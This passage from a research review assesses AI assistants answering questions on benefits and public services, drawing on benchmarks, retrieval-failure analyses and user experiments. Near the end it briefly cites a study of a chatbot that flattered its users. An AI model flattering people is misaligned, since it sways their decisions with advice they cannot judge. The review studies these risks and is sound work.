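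The last conclusion is that models almost never abstain from answering, and that "no advice is better than bad advice". Abstention rates were tiny, and only Kimi K2's was clearly above the classifier's error rate. However, every question has an answer on GOV.UK, so a perfectly informed model would never abstain. A more useful measure would be how often a model abstains when its answer would have been wrong.

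The surplus claims also raise doubts about the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 16.6 more claims per answer than the reference contained, yet had the highest mean score. If each reference fact could support only one claim, S could never exceed K, and an answer with that surplus would need a reference of about 57 facts to score 0.873. The reference answers average 499 characters, or roughly 80 words, far too few for 57 facts. The judge must therefore have accepted many of the surplus claims. Some may have restated the reference in other words, although the paper's human check found that the splitting step rarely produced overlapping claims. The rest would be absent from the reference, and a strict judge would have rejected them.

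This is an inference from averages, and Majithia and colleagues report only minor differences between the judge's marks and human ones. If the inference is right, the published scores overstate precision, and the judge probably marked some false claims as true.

### Public health guidance, with and without answer options

PubHealthBench, a test by the UK Health Security Agency, shows how much the form of the question matters. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has about 8,000 multiple-choice questions based on 687 official documents on subjects such as vaccination, food safety and radiation. A language model wrote each question from a passage of guidance, with one right answer and six wrong ones. Experts reviewed 800 questions and found about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, so the researchers put the highest realistic score at about 97%. The test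 is now part of *Medmarks* (2026), a larger suite of medical benchmarks.

Harris and colleagues tested 24 models on the guidance without letting them search. Three of the best models of early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o1, scored above 90%. That was higher than the 88% scored by five people with no public health training, who could use a search engine and took about two minutes per question.

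The researchers then put 760 of the questions to the models without the answer options, and an automated judge decided whether each answer was consistent with the guidance. The best score was o1's 74%. GPT-4.5 dropped from 92% to 59%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 81% to about 19%. Without options, a model can't recognise the right answer or rule out the wrong ones. Models also often added recommendations that weren't in the British guidance, so the judge could mark an otherwise correct answer wrong. People who ask a chatbot a question get free text, so the lower figures are more relevant to them. The models did somewhat better on guidance for the general public, where o1 scored 86%, than on guidance for clinicians, where it scored 71%.

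How refusals are scored can also change a model's rank. GPT-4o was right on 92% of the multiple-choice questions it answered, but its score fell to 81% when the researchers counted refusals as wrong.

Both British tests included the two Llama models. The 8B and 70B versions scored almost the same on CitizenQuery-UK, at 0.842 and 0.847, but about 19% and 41% on PubHealthBench's free-text questions. The subjects and scoring rules differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a lenient judge could explain why the gap is so small on CitizenQuery-UK.

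Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, reused the 760 free-text questions and marked completeness separately from other qualities. They also compared their judge, the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, with two experts who independently marked the same 100 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On completeness, agreement between the experts was 0.76, and the judge's agreement with each expert was 0.57 and 0.59. On factual consistency, meaning whether the relevant parts of an answer are accurate, agreement between the experts was only 0.46, and the judge's agreement with each was 0.06 and 0.17. An automated judge can thus assess completeness fairly well but accuracy very poorly. Feldman and colleagues treat their accuracy scores as indicative only.

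### Food assistance in the United States

AI tools have been tested more on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, than on most other benefits. SNAP helps more than 37 million low-income Americans buy food. The federal government pays for it and the states run it, with income thresholds, work requirements and deadlines that vary by state.

In an early example, *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino put one question to about 45 models, asking whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could be eligible for a benefit programme. Federal rules limit assets, but states can relax or waive the limit, so a flat "no" would mislead many people. Newer models did much better than older ones. A single question can illustrate progress over time, but not how reliable a model is on the rest of the programme.

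*The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* (Ponak) describes a pilot with 30 questions whose answers experts had checked. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model, averaged around 40% without access to the policy documents. Models generally handled basic income thresholds but had trouble with recent changes in the law, differences between federal and state rules, and families whose members have different immigration statuses. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote 770 difficult multiple-choice questions of the kind caseworkers receive, mainly for an experiment with caseworkers.

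The most detailed results come from Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026). It has 459 questions from all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands, and uses 230 of them for published scores. SNAP experts validated a checklist for each question, with 2,931 criteria in all. A model's score is the share of criteria its answers meet. Each criterion is scored separately, so a model can't make up for a missing exception by repeating something else, as it can under F1@K.

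Vals AI tested models with and without web search, and with either a single reply or a conversation in which another AI model played the client. It published the first version of the benchmark in June 2026 and later revised it. The table gives the average scores of the twelve models that appear in both versions.

| Condition | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply, no search | 41.1% | 28.2% |
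| Single reply, with search | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Conversation, no search | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Conversation, with search | 55.0% | 58.4% |

Answering from training alone, these models generally met fewer than a third of the criteria in the revised version, and the best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, met 37.9%. These results are much worse than the British ones. SNAP questions often depend on state and local procedures, some of which agencies don't publish. Answers also lose marks for every point they omit, so the low scores don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false.

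For the same reason, Vals AI overstated its first results when it wrote that the best model, which scored 71.7%, would give people incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time. An answer that meets five of seven criteria is incomplete, and whether it is harmful depends on which two it misses.

Vals AI concludes from the revised version that conversation helps far more than search, because a model can ask follow-up questions as a good caseworker would, but in the first version the two helped about equally. Some of the gain may have another explanation. In the published sample conversation, the simulated client asks the follow-up questions, and its instructions include points that belong in a good answer, such as the notice period before unused benefits expire. This may lead the model towards the points on the checklist. Real applicants who don't know which facts matter can't give that kind of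 help.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with SNAP experts on 80.6% of the 124 criteria in a trial. When it disagreed, its scoring was more often too harsh (15 cases) than too generous (7), so the true scores may be a little higher. Results for single topics are less reliable, since some are based on fewer than five questions. Immigrant eligibility, which Congress changed in 2025, was among the weaker areas, as it was in Ponak's pilot. Models did better on the new exceptions to work requirements, perhaps because people had discussed them more widely online.

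### Dutch, German and bilingual tests

Government benchmarks outside Britain and the US often cover more qualities of a model but fewer actual rules. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 30 models for the City of Amsterdam on factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. Its factuality test uses 100 items from each of two general-knowledge benchmarks, translated into Dutch, so a model could score well without knowing the rules on Dutch housing benefit.

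The Amsterdam study's advisers said that a model may fail to answer as long as it is honest about its limits. The researchers therefore measured honesty separately from factuality, as whether a model acknowledges what it doesn't know. Models with high factuality did not necessarily have high honesty, so an agency that chooses a model by accuracy alone could end up with one that guesses when it should decline.

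*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models for the German public sector on summarising, answering questions and extracting topics. No model was best at everything, and size was a poor predictor of quality. *MÖVE* keeps some of its datasets private because published test questions may have been in the training data, which would inflate a model's score. CitizenQuery-UK also has a private portion, but its published scores come from the public portion.

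*POLIS-Bench* (2025), a bilingual test of government policy tasks, comes closer to testing eligibility decisions. Models must find and interpret clauses, propose solutions, and judge whether a case complies with a policy. Judging compliance was the hardest of the three tasks. Deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit is similar, since it also means applying a rule to particular facts.

### Adding search to the same models

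A model's score without search does not reliably predict how a tool built on it will perform. When Feldman and colleagues gave models retrieved passages from the public health guidance, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 80.0% to 97.9% on the multiple-choice questions, well above the 92.5% that GPT-4.5 had scored from training alone. The conditions were favourable, because each question came from a single passage that was in the collection. Free-text questions remained harder. The medium-sized and large models gave complete answers about 88% to 97% of the time, but even the best kept to the relevant passage in only 64% of its answers.

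Search and conversation can also change how models rank. In Vals AI's revised results, Gemini 3.5 Flash came first of twelve models without search or conversation, but seventh with both. An agency choosing a model for an official assistant therefore needs to test the whole tool, as the British government did to measure GOV.UK Chat's accuracy. CIVI, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests models that can search the web.

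Most of these results also describe models that their developers have replaced. The leading models on PubHealthBench date from 2024 and early 2025. By October 2026, Vals AI's leaderboard included successors to several models in the CitizenQuery-UK table, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 led that leaderboard with 76.9%, compared with 68.1% for the best of the twelve earlier models under the same conditions. Vals AI tests the newer models only with search and conversation, so its results don't show how much more they know without that help.

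## Tests of assistants that search for the answer, and where they fail

An assistant that searches can look up a rule it never learned, but it can fail to search, to find the right page or to follow what the page says.

In 2023, legal research companies advertised that their AI tools avoided or eliminated hallucinations by retrieving real legal documents. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. These rates describe products from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Later studies have tested general-purpose models that run their own web searches, and have tried to identify which step fails. CIVI, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, includes search, and Majithia and colleagues list it as a future addition to CitizenQuery-UK.

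### How CIVI works

Three experts chose 576 pages from official websites in Canada, the US and Australia, with 16 pages for each combination of country, level of government (federal, state or provincial, and local) and subject (public order and safety, economic affairs, health, and social protection). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions from these pages, with wrong options that altered details, such as a deadline or an income threshold, or used common misconceptions. Two researchers checked all 4,354 questions against the source pages and kept 4,097.

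One question is about how to get a criminal record check in Australia. Of the eight options, the two correct ones are applying through an accredited body and applying through a police agency. A model has to choose exactly those two. There are 255 possible selections, so guessing almost never works. But one extra option makes the whole answer wrong, so some failed answers were mostly right.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, letting each run up to three rounds of searches and retrieve up to ten pages. For comparison, five people answered 150 of the questions with any search engine they liked and no time limit.

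### Scores, searches and citations

The five people averaged 92.7% on the 150 questions they answered. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.3% on those questions and 78.3% on the full benchmark.

| Model | Correct | Searched, all questions | Searched, federal | Searched, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% | 62.4% | 41.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 69.8% | 40.4% | 93.3% |
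| GPT-5.2 Chat | 68.5% | 47.4% | 19.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 99% or more | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4% | 13.5% | 5.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.2% | 22.7% | 9.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.2% | 69.1% | 41.7% | 91.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 55.3% | 75.0% | 57.2% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | 99% or more | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 99% or more | 99% or more | 99% or more |

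Mean accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because training data contains less local material. The gap varied widely by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.5 points lower on local questions than on federal ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.9 points higher. Accuracy differed less between countries, ranging from an average of 59.1% for Canada to 63.4% for the US.

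The two least accurate models searched almost every time, so frequent searching doesn't make a model accurate. The researchers also ran the same models with search switched off, and on average the models scored 10 points higher with search. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception. The published figures imply that it scored about 66.5% without search, roughly four points more than with it.

A single retrieval helped much less. When the researchers submitted each question once, exactly as worded, and gave the model the top three results, average accuracy rose by less than one point. A model that can search repeatedly can reword a query after poor results, which may explain much of the difference. The finding doesn't apply directly to a tool such as GOV.UK Chat, which searches a prepared collection of official pages instead of the open web.

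Liu and colleagues also checked what share of the models' citations led to official sites. For a question about San Francisco, for example, these were the websites of the city, California and the federal government. Each model's average share was between 63% and 71%. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was among those with lower shares, while GPT-5.4-mini, seventh for accuracy, was among those with higher shares. Users therefore can't judge an answer by its official-looking links. The measure is also based only on the web address, so a link can count as official even if the page doesn't support the answer.

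### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

The researchers then sorted every wrong answer into one of four categories.

1. They switched off search, gave the model the official page behind the question, and asked again. If the model was still wrong, they classed the failure as a misreading.
2. If the model was now right, they looked at the record of its first attempt. They checked whether it had searched at all and, if so, whether the official page was among the results.

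| Outcome | What happened in the first attempt | Average share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No search | The model answered from training alone | 34.5% |
| Page not found | The model searched but did not retrieve the official page | 37.6% |
| Page found but not followed | The model retrieved the page and still answered wrongly | About 23% to 26% |
| Page misread | The model was wrong even with the page supplied | 2.3% to 4.8%, depending on the model |

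The third share is what remains after subtracting the others. The misreading figure is a share of each model's wrong answers, although the accompanying chart scales its bars to overall error rates. As a share of all questions, misreading is at most about 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Liu and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main problem, since the first two outcomes make up 72.1% of failures. That share ranged from 48.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 92.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, so the remedy depends on the model. Gemini 3 Flash rarely searched, so making it search more is an obvious first step. DeepSeek V3.2 already searched almost every time, and in nearly half of its failures it had the right page and didn't follow it.

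The categories are not clear-cut. "Page not found" means that the model didn't retrieve the page the question was based on, so if it found the same rule on another official page and ignored it, the failure still counts as a retrieval problem. "No search" doesn't establish that a search would have succeeded. In the rerun, the model had only one relevant page, typically about 1,000 words long, with no other results to confuse it.

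Models may sometimes fail to follow a page they have found because other search results mislead them. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) gave three models the rules on what property a couple can protect from creditors and asked for the smallest amount that would remain unprotected. All three answered all 69 cases correctly. When the researchers added a benchmark's intermediate amounts, some of which were wrong, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 50 correctly, Gemma 4 answered 65 and GPT6 Luna answered 66. An outdated page among the search results could mislead a model in a similar way.

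In the childcare example in Liu and colleagues' paper, GPT-5.4 quoted a rule correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it in the same reply. In Australia, parents of a secondary-school child who needs supervision may still get a subsidy if the child is 13 or under, or is 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 chose the option "aged 13–18 years and needs supervision" and left out "13 years of age or under".

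### What CIVI leaves out

CIVI probably understates both misreading and omission. Each question can be answered in full from one page, without facts about the user. The answer options also include the relevant conditions. In the Heating Grant example, the options might include "households with a child under five" as an exemption, and the model would only have to recognise it, whereas an assistant helping a real tenant would have to bring it up unprompted.

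The comparison with people is also rough. The five volunteers came from the researchers' personal networks and had unlimited time and searches, while the models could retrieve at most ten pages per question. The volunteers' score shows that attentive people can find most of the answers, but it doesn't measure how well a hurried or worried claimant would do.

All ten models used the same search service, Exa, which makes the comparison fairer, but commercial assistants have their own search systems and may do better or worse. Newer models have come out since the test, so the exact scores are probably out of date. The share of failures due to each cause may also have changed, since a model that searches more often will have fewer failures of the first kind.

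### Everyday wording and answers spread over several pages

Claimants often don't know the official name of what they need. In *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, Sapru (2026) collected 51 passages on US benefit rules and wrote 25 requests, each in both official and everyday language. For example, someone whose "heat is about to get shut off" needs the passage on the Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program.

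A standard word-matching search put the right passage in the top five for all 25 requests when they used official wording, but for only 11 (44%) when they used everyday wording. On average, the official versions shared 63% of their meaningful words with the right passage, and the everyday versions shared 11%. Adding a list that translated terms such as "food stamps" into official names raised the everyday score to 80%. That figure is an upper bound because the same process produced both the list and the requests.

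All three search methods in the experiment depended on matching words. GOV.UK Chat's search compares meanings instead, and a language model can also replace "food stamps" with the official name before it searches. Sapru leaves open how much of the gap would remain with these methods. The experiment is still a warning that a tool can fail on claimants' questions even if it scores perfectly on test questions written by officials.

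Some answers also require combining several pages, such as a state's rules and a city's application procedure. Little direct evidence shows how well assistants handle government questions of this kind, but they do poorly on general ones. *GISA* (2026), a benchmark of general information-seeking tasks, reports that the best model got 19.3% of answers exactly right, and that models did worse on tasks that required planning and gathering information comprehensively.

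*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents on questions that take a chain of searches to answer, with at least one ambiguous step in each. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, passed 63.6% of the intermediate steps but reached the right final answer only 43.1% of the time. An early mistake can send all the later searches in the wrong direction. Only 10 of the 211 questions concern policy or law, and most of the material is in Chinese.

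### Rules with conditions and exceptions

Even with the right document, a model may give an answer without the conditions attached to it. Xiao and Cai tested three models on 285 questions from a benchmark called ConditionalQA, giving them a policy document and a scenario with each question. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 58.6% when only the answer counted and 34.6% when it also had to state the right conditions. This is much worse than the low misreading rate in CIVI would suggest, though the two tests mark answers differently.

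Haiku must have added unnecessary conditions to some answers as well as omitting necessary ones, because its score fell by the equivalent of about 68 questions and only 63 of the 285 have conditional answers. Unnecessary conditions can also do harm, by discouraging people who qualify.

Some of the reference answers are wrong. In one case, an employer plans 25 redundancies without a full consultation, and the question is whether it is acceptable not to consult. The reference answer is an unconditional yes, although the supplied guidance says employers "should always consult employees".

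Faulty scoring can distort results far more than this. In a test using 96 tax calculations from another benchmark, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. It also marked every answer wrong when the correct tax was zero. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults, the three models' scores for the same answers rose from 8 or 9 correct to between 87 and 91.

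*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) used tax cases from the same original collection, and the best score on its 35 hardest calculations was much lower, at 44.4%. It tested older models, deliberately chose hard cases and allowed an error of $1, whereas Xiao and Cai allowed about 10%. Neither result shows how often an ordinary taxpayer would get the right amount, because hard cases aren't typical and a 10% error is too large for someone filing a return.

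Dou and colleagues also tested models on 78 difficult yes-or-no questions about state housing law, giving them the relevant statute. The best score was about 47, while random guessing would score about 50 if the answers were evenly split. Scores this low suggest that the selection favoured questions models get wrong, or that some reference answers are faulty.

Models can also fail on rules with exceptions to exceptions, where one condition removes a requirement and another restores it. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on such rules for Aethis, a company that sells a competing approach in which a language model translates the rules into code and a conventional program applies them. The leading models answered all 43 scenarios correctly under a simpler set of eligibility rules. But in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 scenarios wrong under an invented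 spacecraft law with nested exceptions, each time rejecting an applicant who qualified.

The researchers ran each of the seven scenarios ten times, and the model was wrong every time. When they told it more explicitly how to handle exemptions, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly approved 20 applicants.

When the researchers repeated the original test in April, the error rate had fallen from about 10% to 1.5%, although the model's name had not changed. Unannounced changes like this could presumably also make a model worse. An agency that tests an assistant only once, before launch, may later be running a system that behaves differently.

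### Asking for the missing fact

The tenant in the Heating Grant example doesn't mention her child, so her assistant has to ask. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) tested how well assistants ask for missing facts, using the rules of 82 New York City benefits and other opportunities. A language model played a member of an invented household of up to six people. The assistant had the rules but knew nothing about the household. It asked one question at a time, decided when it knew enough, and then judged which benefits the household could get. The researchers wrote programs to work out the correct answers.

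They scored the judgments with F1, which combines the share of real entitlements the assistant found with the share of its positive answers that were right. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, scored 35.7, about the same as random guessing (36.3). Models often stopped asking questions too early and tended to ask only about the user, overlooking the rest of the household. An assistant could miss the tenant's child this way.

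Toles and colleagues then had GPT-4o turn each benefit's rules into a short program. The program runs until it needs a fact it doesn't have, such as a child's age. The assistant asks the user for it, stores the answer and reruns the program, until there is a result for every benefit. This raised the score to 55.6 with about the same number of questions. But in the set of households chosen to cover as many different situations as possible, the assistant still found only 39% of the benefits they qualified for. On that set its accuracy was 63.3%, while one researcher, playing the assistant on 39 cases, reached 89.7%. The method also could not continue if the user answered "I don't know".

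GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may ask better questions, but evidence from 2026 suggests that models still often miss the need to ask. The models that Tao and colleagues tested often failed to notice ambiguity, although between 79% and 95% of their clarifying questions were on target. Models that kept searching instead of asking often did worse than if they had guessed. A reminder to look out for ambiguity raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%, but it didn't help all of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

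How well a model asks questions also depends on what kind of information is missing. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that models asked better questions when a specific fact was missing than when they had to infer what the user wanted. In *QuestBench* (2025), models chose the right question almost every time in simple maths problems but struggled to pass 50% in logic and planning problems. Eligibility rules usually call for specific facts, which should make the task easier, but a rule with many interacting conditions is closer to a logic problem.

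Poor retrieval can also keep an assistant from asking the user a question it should ask. *Retrieval Challenges in Low-Resource Public Service Information* (2026) describes an assistant for finding food pantries that correctly answered an average of 48% of 50 simulated queries across two small, older models. It often returned pantries outside the user's area, failed to ask where the user was, or mishandled conditions such as a requirement to show ID. In the tenant's case, an assistant that retrieves the income limit without the exemption has no reason to ask whether she has a young child.

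## Experiments with users: whether people notice errors and heed warnings

The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the reader does with it. A reader who believes it may lose a year's benefit, but one who has doubts can check the official page or call the agency, which may take only a few minutes. Researchers have run experiments with people to find out how often readers believe or doubt wrong answers, because testing an assistant on its own can't show this.

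### Caseworkers and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Gosciak and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to a real benefits enquiry. In mid-2025 they recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people claim benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP and was told not to look anything up. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each one. The researchers set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% for some caseworkers to 100% for others.

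The control group got 49% right, on questions chosen to be difficult. Caseworkers averaged 57% when 53% to 73% of the chatbot's suggestions were correct, 73% when 80% to 93% were correct, and 76% when at least 96% were correct. Even a mediocre chatbot therefore helped on average, but wrong suggestions substantially reduced accuracy. The next table shows the share of caseworkers' answers that were right on the 35 questions for which the researchers had both a correct and a wrong suggestion.

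| Questions | With a wrong suggestion | With no suggestion | With a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| Medium (11) | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| Hard (20) | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 18.5% | 38.0% | 72.9% |

By these figures, a chatbot has to be much more accurate on easy questions than on hard ones to do more good than harm. On hard questions, a correct suggestion adds 45 points and a wrong one takes away 9, so a chatbot helps on balance if it is right more than 17% of the time. On easy questions, a correct suggestion adds only 10 points and a wrong one takes away 45, so it has to be right more than about 81% of the time. The second threshold is rough because it rests on four questions, but it suggests that a chatbot does the most harm on questions its users could have answered without it.

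The caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not vary significantly with its quality. As a result, they also ignored a lot of good advice. Even with a perfect chatbot, they got only 65% of the hard questions right.

Gosciak and colleagues think the larger problem is that people don't follow good advice, because chatbots are improving quickly. But people who can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones would follow more of both if they trusted the chatbot more, so encouraging trust makes sense only if the chatbot is very accurate.

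The experiment probably overstates both effects, because experts picked the most helpful correct suggestion and the most plausible wrong one for each question, and participants didn't have to work out what to type. The real chatbot behind the study, built by the company Nava, answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but 76% of a subset when it had to write its own answers. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of the 61 caseworkers in a 14-week pilot used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and that use declined over time.

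### Members of the public

Unlike caseworkers, most claimants don't know the system. In November 2023 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that studies behaviour and public policy, ran an experiment with about 5,000 UK adults, described in its *AI chatbots in public services* (2023). Participants answered six questions about two everyday problems, a landlord who raises the rent by 35% during a fixed-term tenancy and a constipated child. Everyone used official web pages, and four of the five groups also had a chatbot that drew on the same pages.

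The groups with a chatbot scored slightly lower than the group without one, although BIT found no inaccurate answers when it reviewed the conversations. Only 40% of the people who saw a chatbot sent it a message. Those who did scored higher than those who didn't, perhaps because they were already more diligent. BIT suspects that the chatbot distracted people, since the answers were already on a short, clear page. It expects chatbots to be more useful for complicated rules.

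Other British trials were more favourable. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in which talking to a chatbot taught people as much about political issues as searching the internet themselves. But political facts are the same for everybody, unlike the answers to citizen queries.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people use AI advice, including a medical trial by Bean and colleagues. In the trial, lay people worked through ten clinical scenarios with leading models. They identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used whatever they normally would. Similar problems can arise with benefits, because a claimant also has to decide what to mention and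 make sense of the reply. The size of the gap may differ, since diagnosing an illness from symptoms is a different task from applying a written rule.

Some evidence suggests that people leave out important facts when they ask about the law. In *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates read the facts of a Chinese civil case for two minutes and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. The eight law students included 86.6% of the facts that experts considered key, and the eight other students included 68.1%, in messages of similar length. The sample is tiny. People may also remember their own disputes better than a stranger's, though they may be no better at judging which facts matter.

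### AI advice and a lawyer's advice

People seem at least as willing to act on legal advice from a model as on a lawyer's. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed 100 UK residents 18 short cases on traffic, planning and property law, half with advice from GPT-4o and half with advice from a specialist lawyer. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Those who didn't know its source gave the model's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74, a medium-sized effect (standardised difference 0.55). Those who did know gave 7.42 and 7.30, too close to count as a difference. In a second experiment, 78 people who didn't know the source gave 7.08 and 6.82, a smaller gap in the same direction.

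In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the model's answers from the lawyers' and did only a little better than chance, scoring 0.59 where guessing would score 0.5. The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers' but harder to read, and participants may have taken complex language as a sign of expertise. The lawyers' hedging may also have counted against them.

The researchers did not check whether the advice was correct, so the ratings don't show that people preferred bad advice. But in one worrying published case, a homeowner asks about a metal fence that the council has rejected because of its colour and material. The lawyer explains that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. The model's answer omits this rule and recommends complying with the council. The ratings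 are averaged across all 18 cases, so we can't tell how people rated this one, but nothing in the model's answer would alert a reader to the missing rule.

### Source links

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether links help people reject wrong answers. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented AI system that was wrong half the time. The answers included an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often people adopted the system's answer.

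| What came with the answer | Adopted a correct answer | Adopted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People adopted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided, so the useful comparison is between the rows. Explanations made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But assistants that provide links usually explain their answers too, and when an explanation was present, links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only about six points.

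One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the system was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Either clicking helped or careful people clicked more, but people who clicked still got the question wrong most of the time. Low click rates are common. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users opened about 12% of its references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates of any assistant in the study.

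All the links in the experiment by Kim and colleagues led to real and mostly accurate pages, but bad links can do harm because people may take them as a sign of quality without opening them. In a large experiment reported in *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), references increased trust in AI search results even when the references were wrong or invented.

### Stated uncertainty and warnings

An assistant can also signal doubt about an answer, for example by writing "I'm not sure" or highlighting the words it is least certain of. Kim and colleagues report that in earlier studies some of these signals helped people judge when to rely on an answer and others didn't. The signals are useful only if the system is less certain when it is wrong, and a model that hasn't retrieved an exception to a rule may be as certain of a wrong answer as of a right one.

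General warnings are the easiest measure to introduce, but Blanchard and colleagues found that their effects were the weakest and most mixed of all the measures reviewed. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the false information they saw. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports the same pattern for a chatbot that flattered its users. Detailed labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but no label made them less susceptible to its advice.

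BIT tested a chatbot on a government page that opened with a warning about the limits of AI advice. BIT reported that 59% of people in that group considered AI trustworthy, the same share as with an otherwise identical chatbot that gave no warning, and more than the 46% in the group with no chatbot.

A general warning gives the reader no reason to doubt one answer more than another. More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which people caught more errors, in three kinds of task, after reading a description of where the system tended to fail. A benefits assistant could warn, for instance, that it often gets recently changed rules wrong. Agencies have reason to look for something better than the standard disclaimer, because it can weaken a user's legal position, as described earlier, without making her more careful.

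### False statements and omissions

Studies find fairly consistently that people who don't already know a subject usually miss false statements about it. Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, planted errors in answers to ten questions and deliberately made them easy to detect. One answer recommended a Spanish region for a type of wine that it doesn't produce. Online workers still failed to recognise the errors, and a missing or invalid source didn't lower their confidence. People do better when an answer contradicts itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants accepted 83.3% of wrong answers with a consistent explanation and 69.7% of those with an inconsistent one.

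An omission is harder to check than a false statement because the reader has nothing to look up, as *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) points out in discussing a search result that left out two critical pieces of information. The searcher noticed one reason for concern only after opening the source, where automatic highlighting of the quoted passage drew attention to the text nearby. In the Heating Grant example, a link that opened the official page at the income limit might lead the tenant to the exemption for young children, if that text was nearby and she kept reading.

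There is very little direct evidence on how often people notice omissions. None of the 18 studies in the table by Blanchard and colleagues set out to test whether readers notice a missing condition. Łajewska and colleagues found that people recognised incomplete answers more easily than false ones, but by "incomplete" they meant one-sided, such as an answer about President Nixon's legacy that dwells on Watergate. Most readers know that a controversial subject has another side, but they have no similar way of knowing that a grant has an exemption. All 21 participants in *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) complained that AI answers lacked detail, but people can notice this without knowing what is missing.

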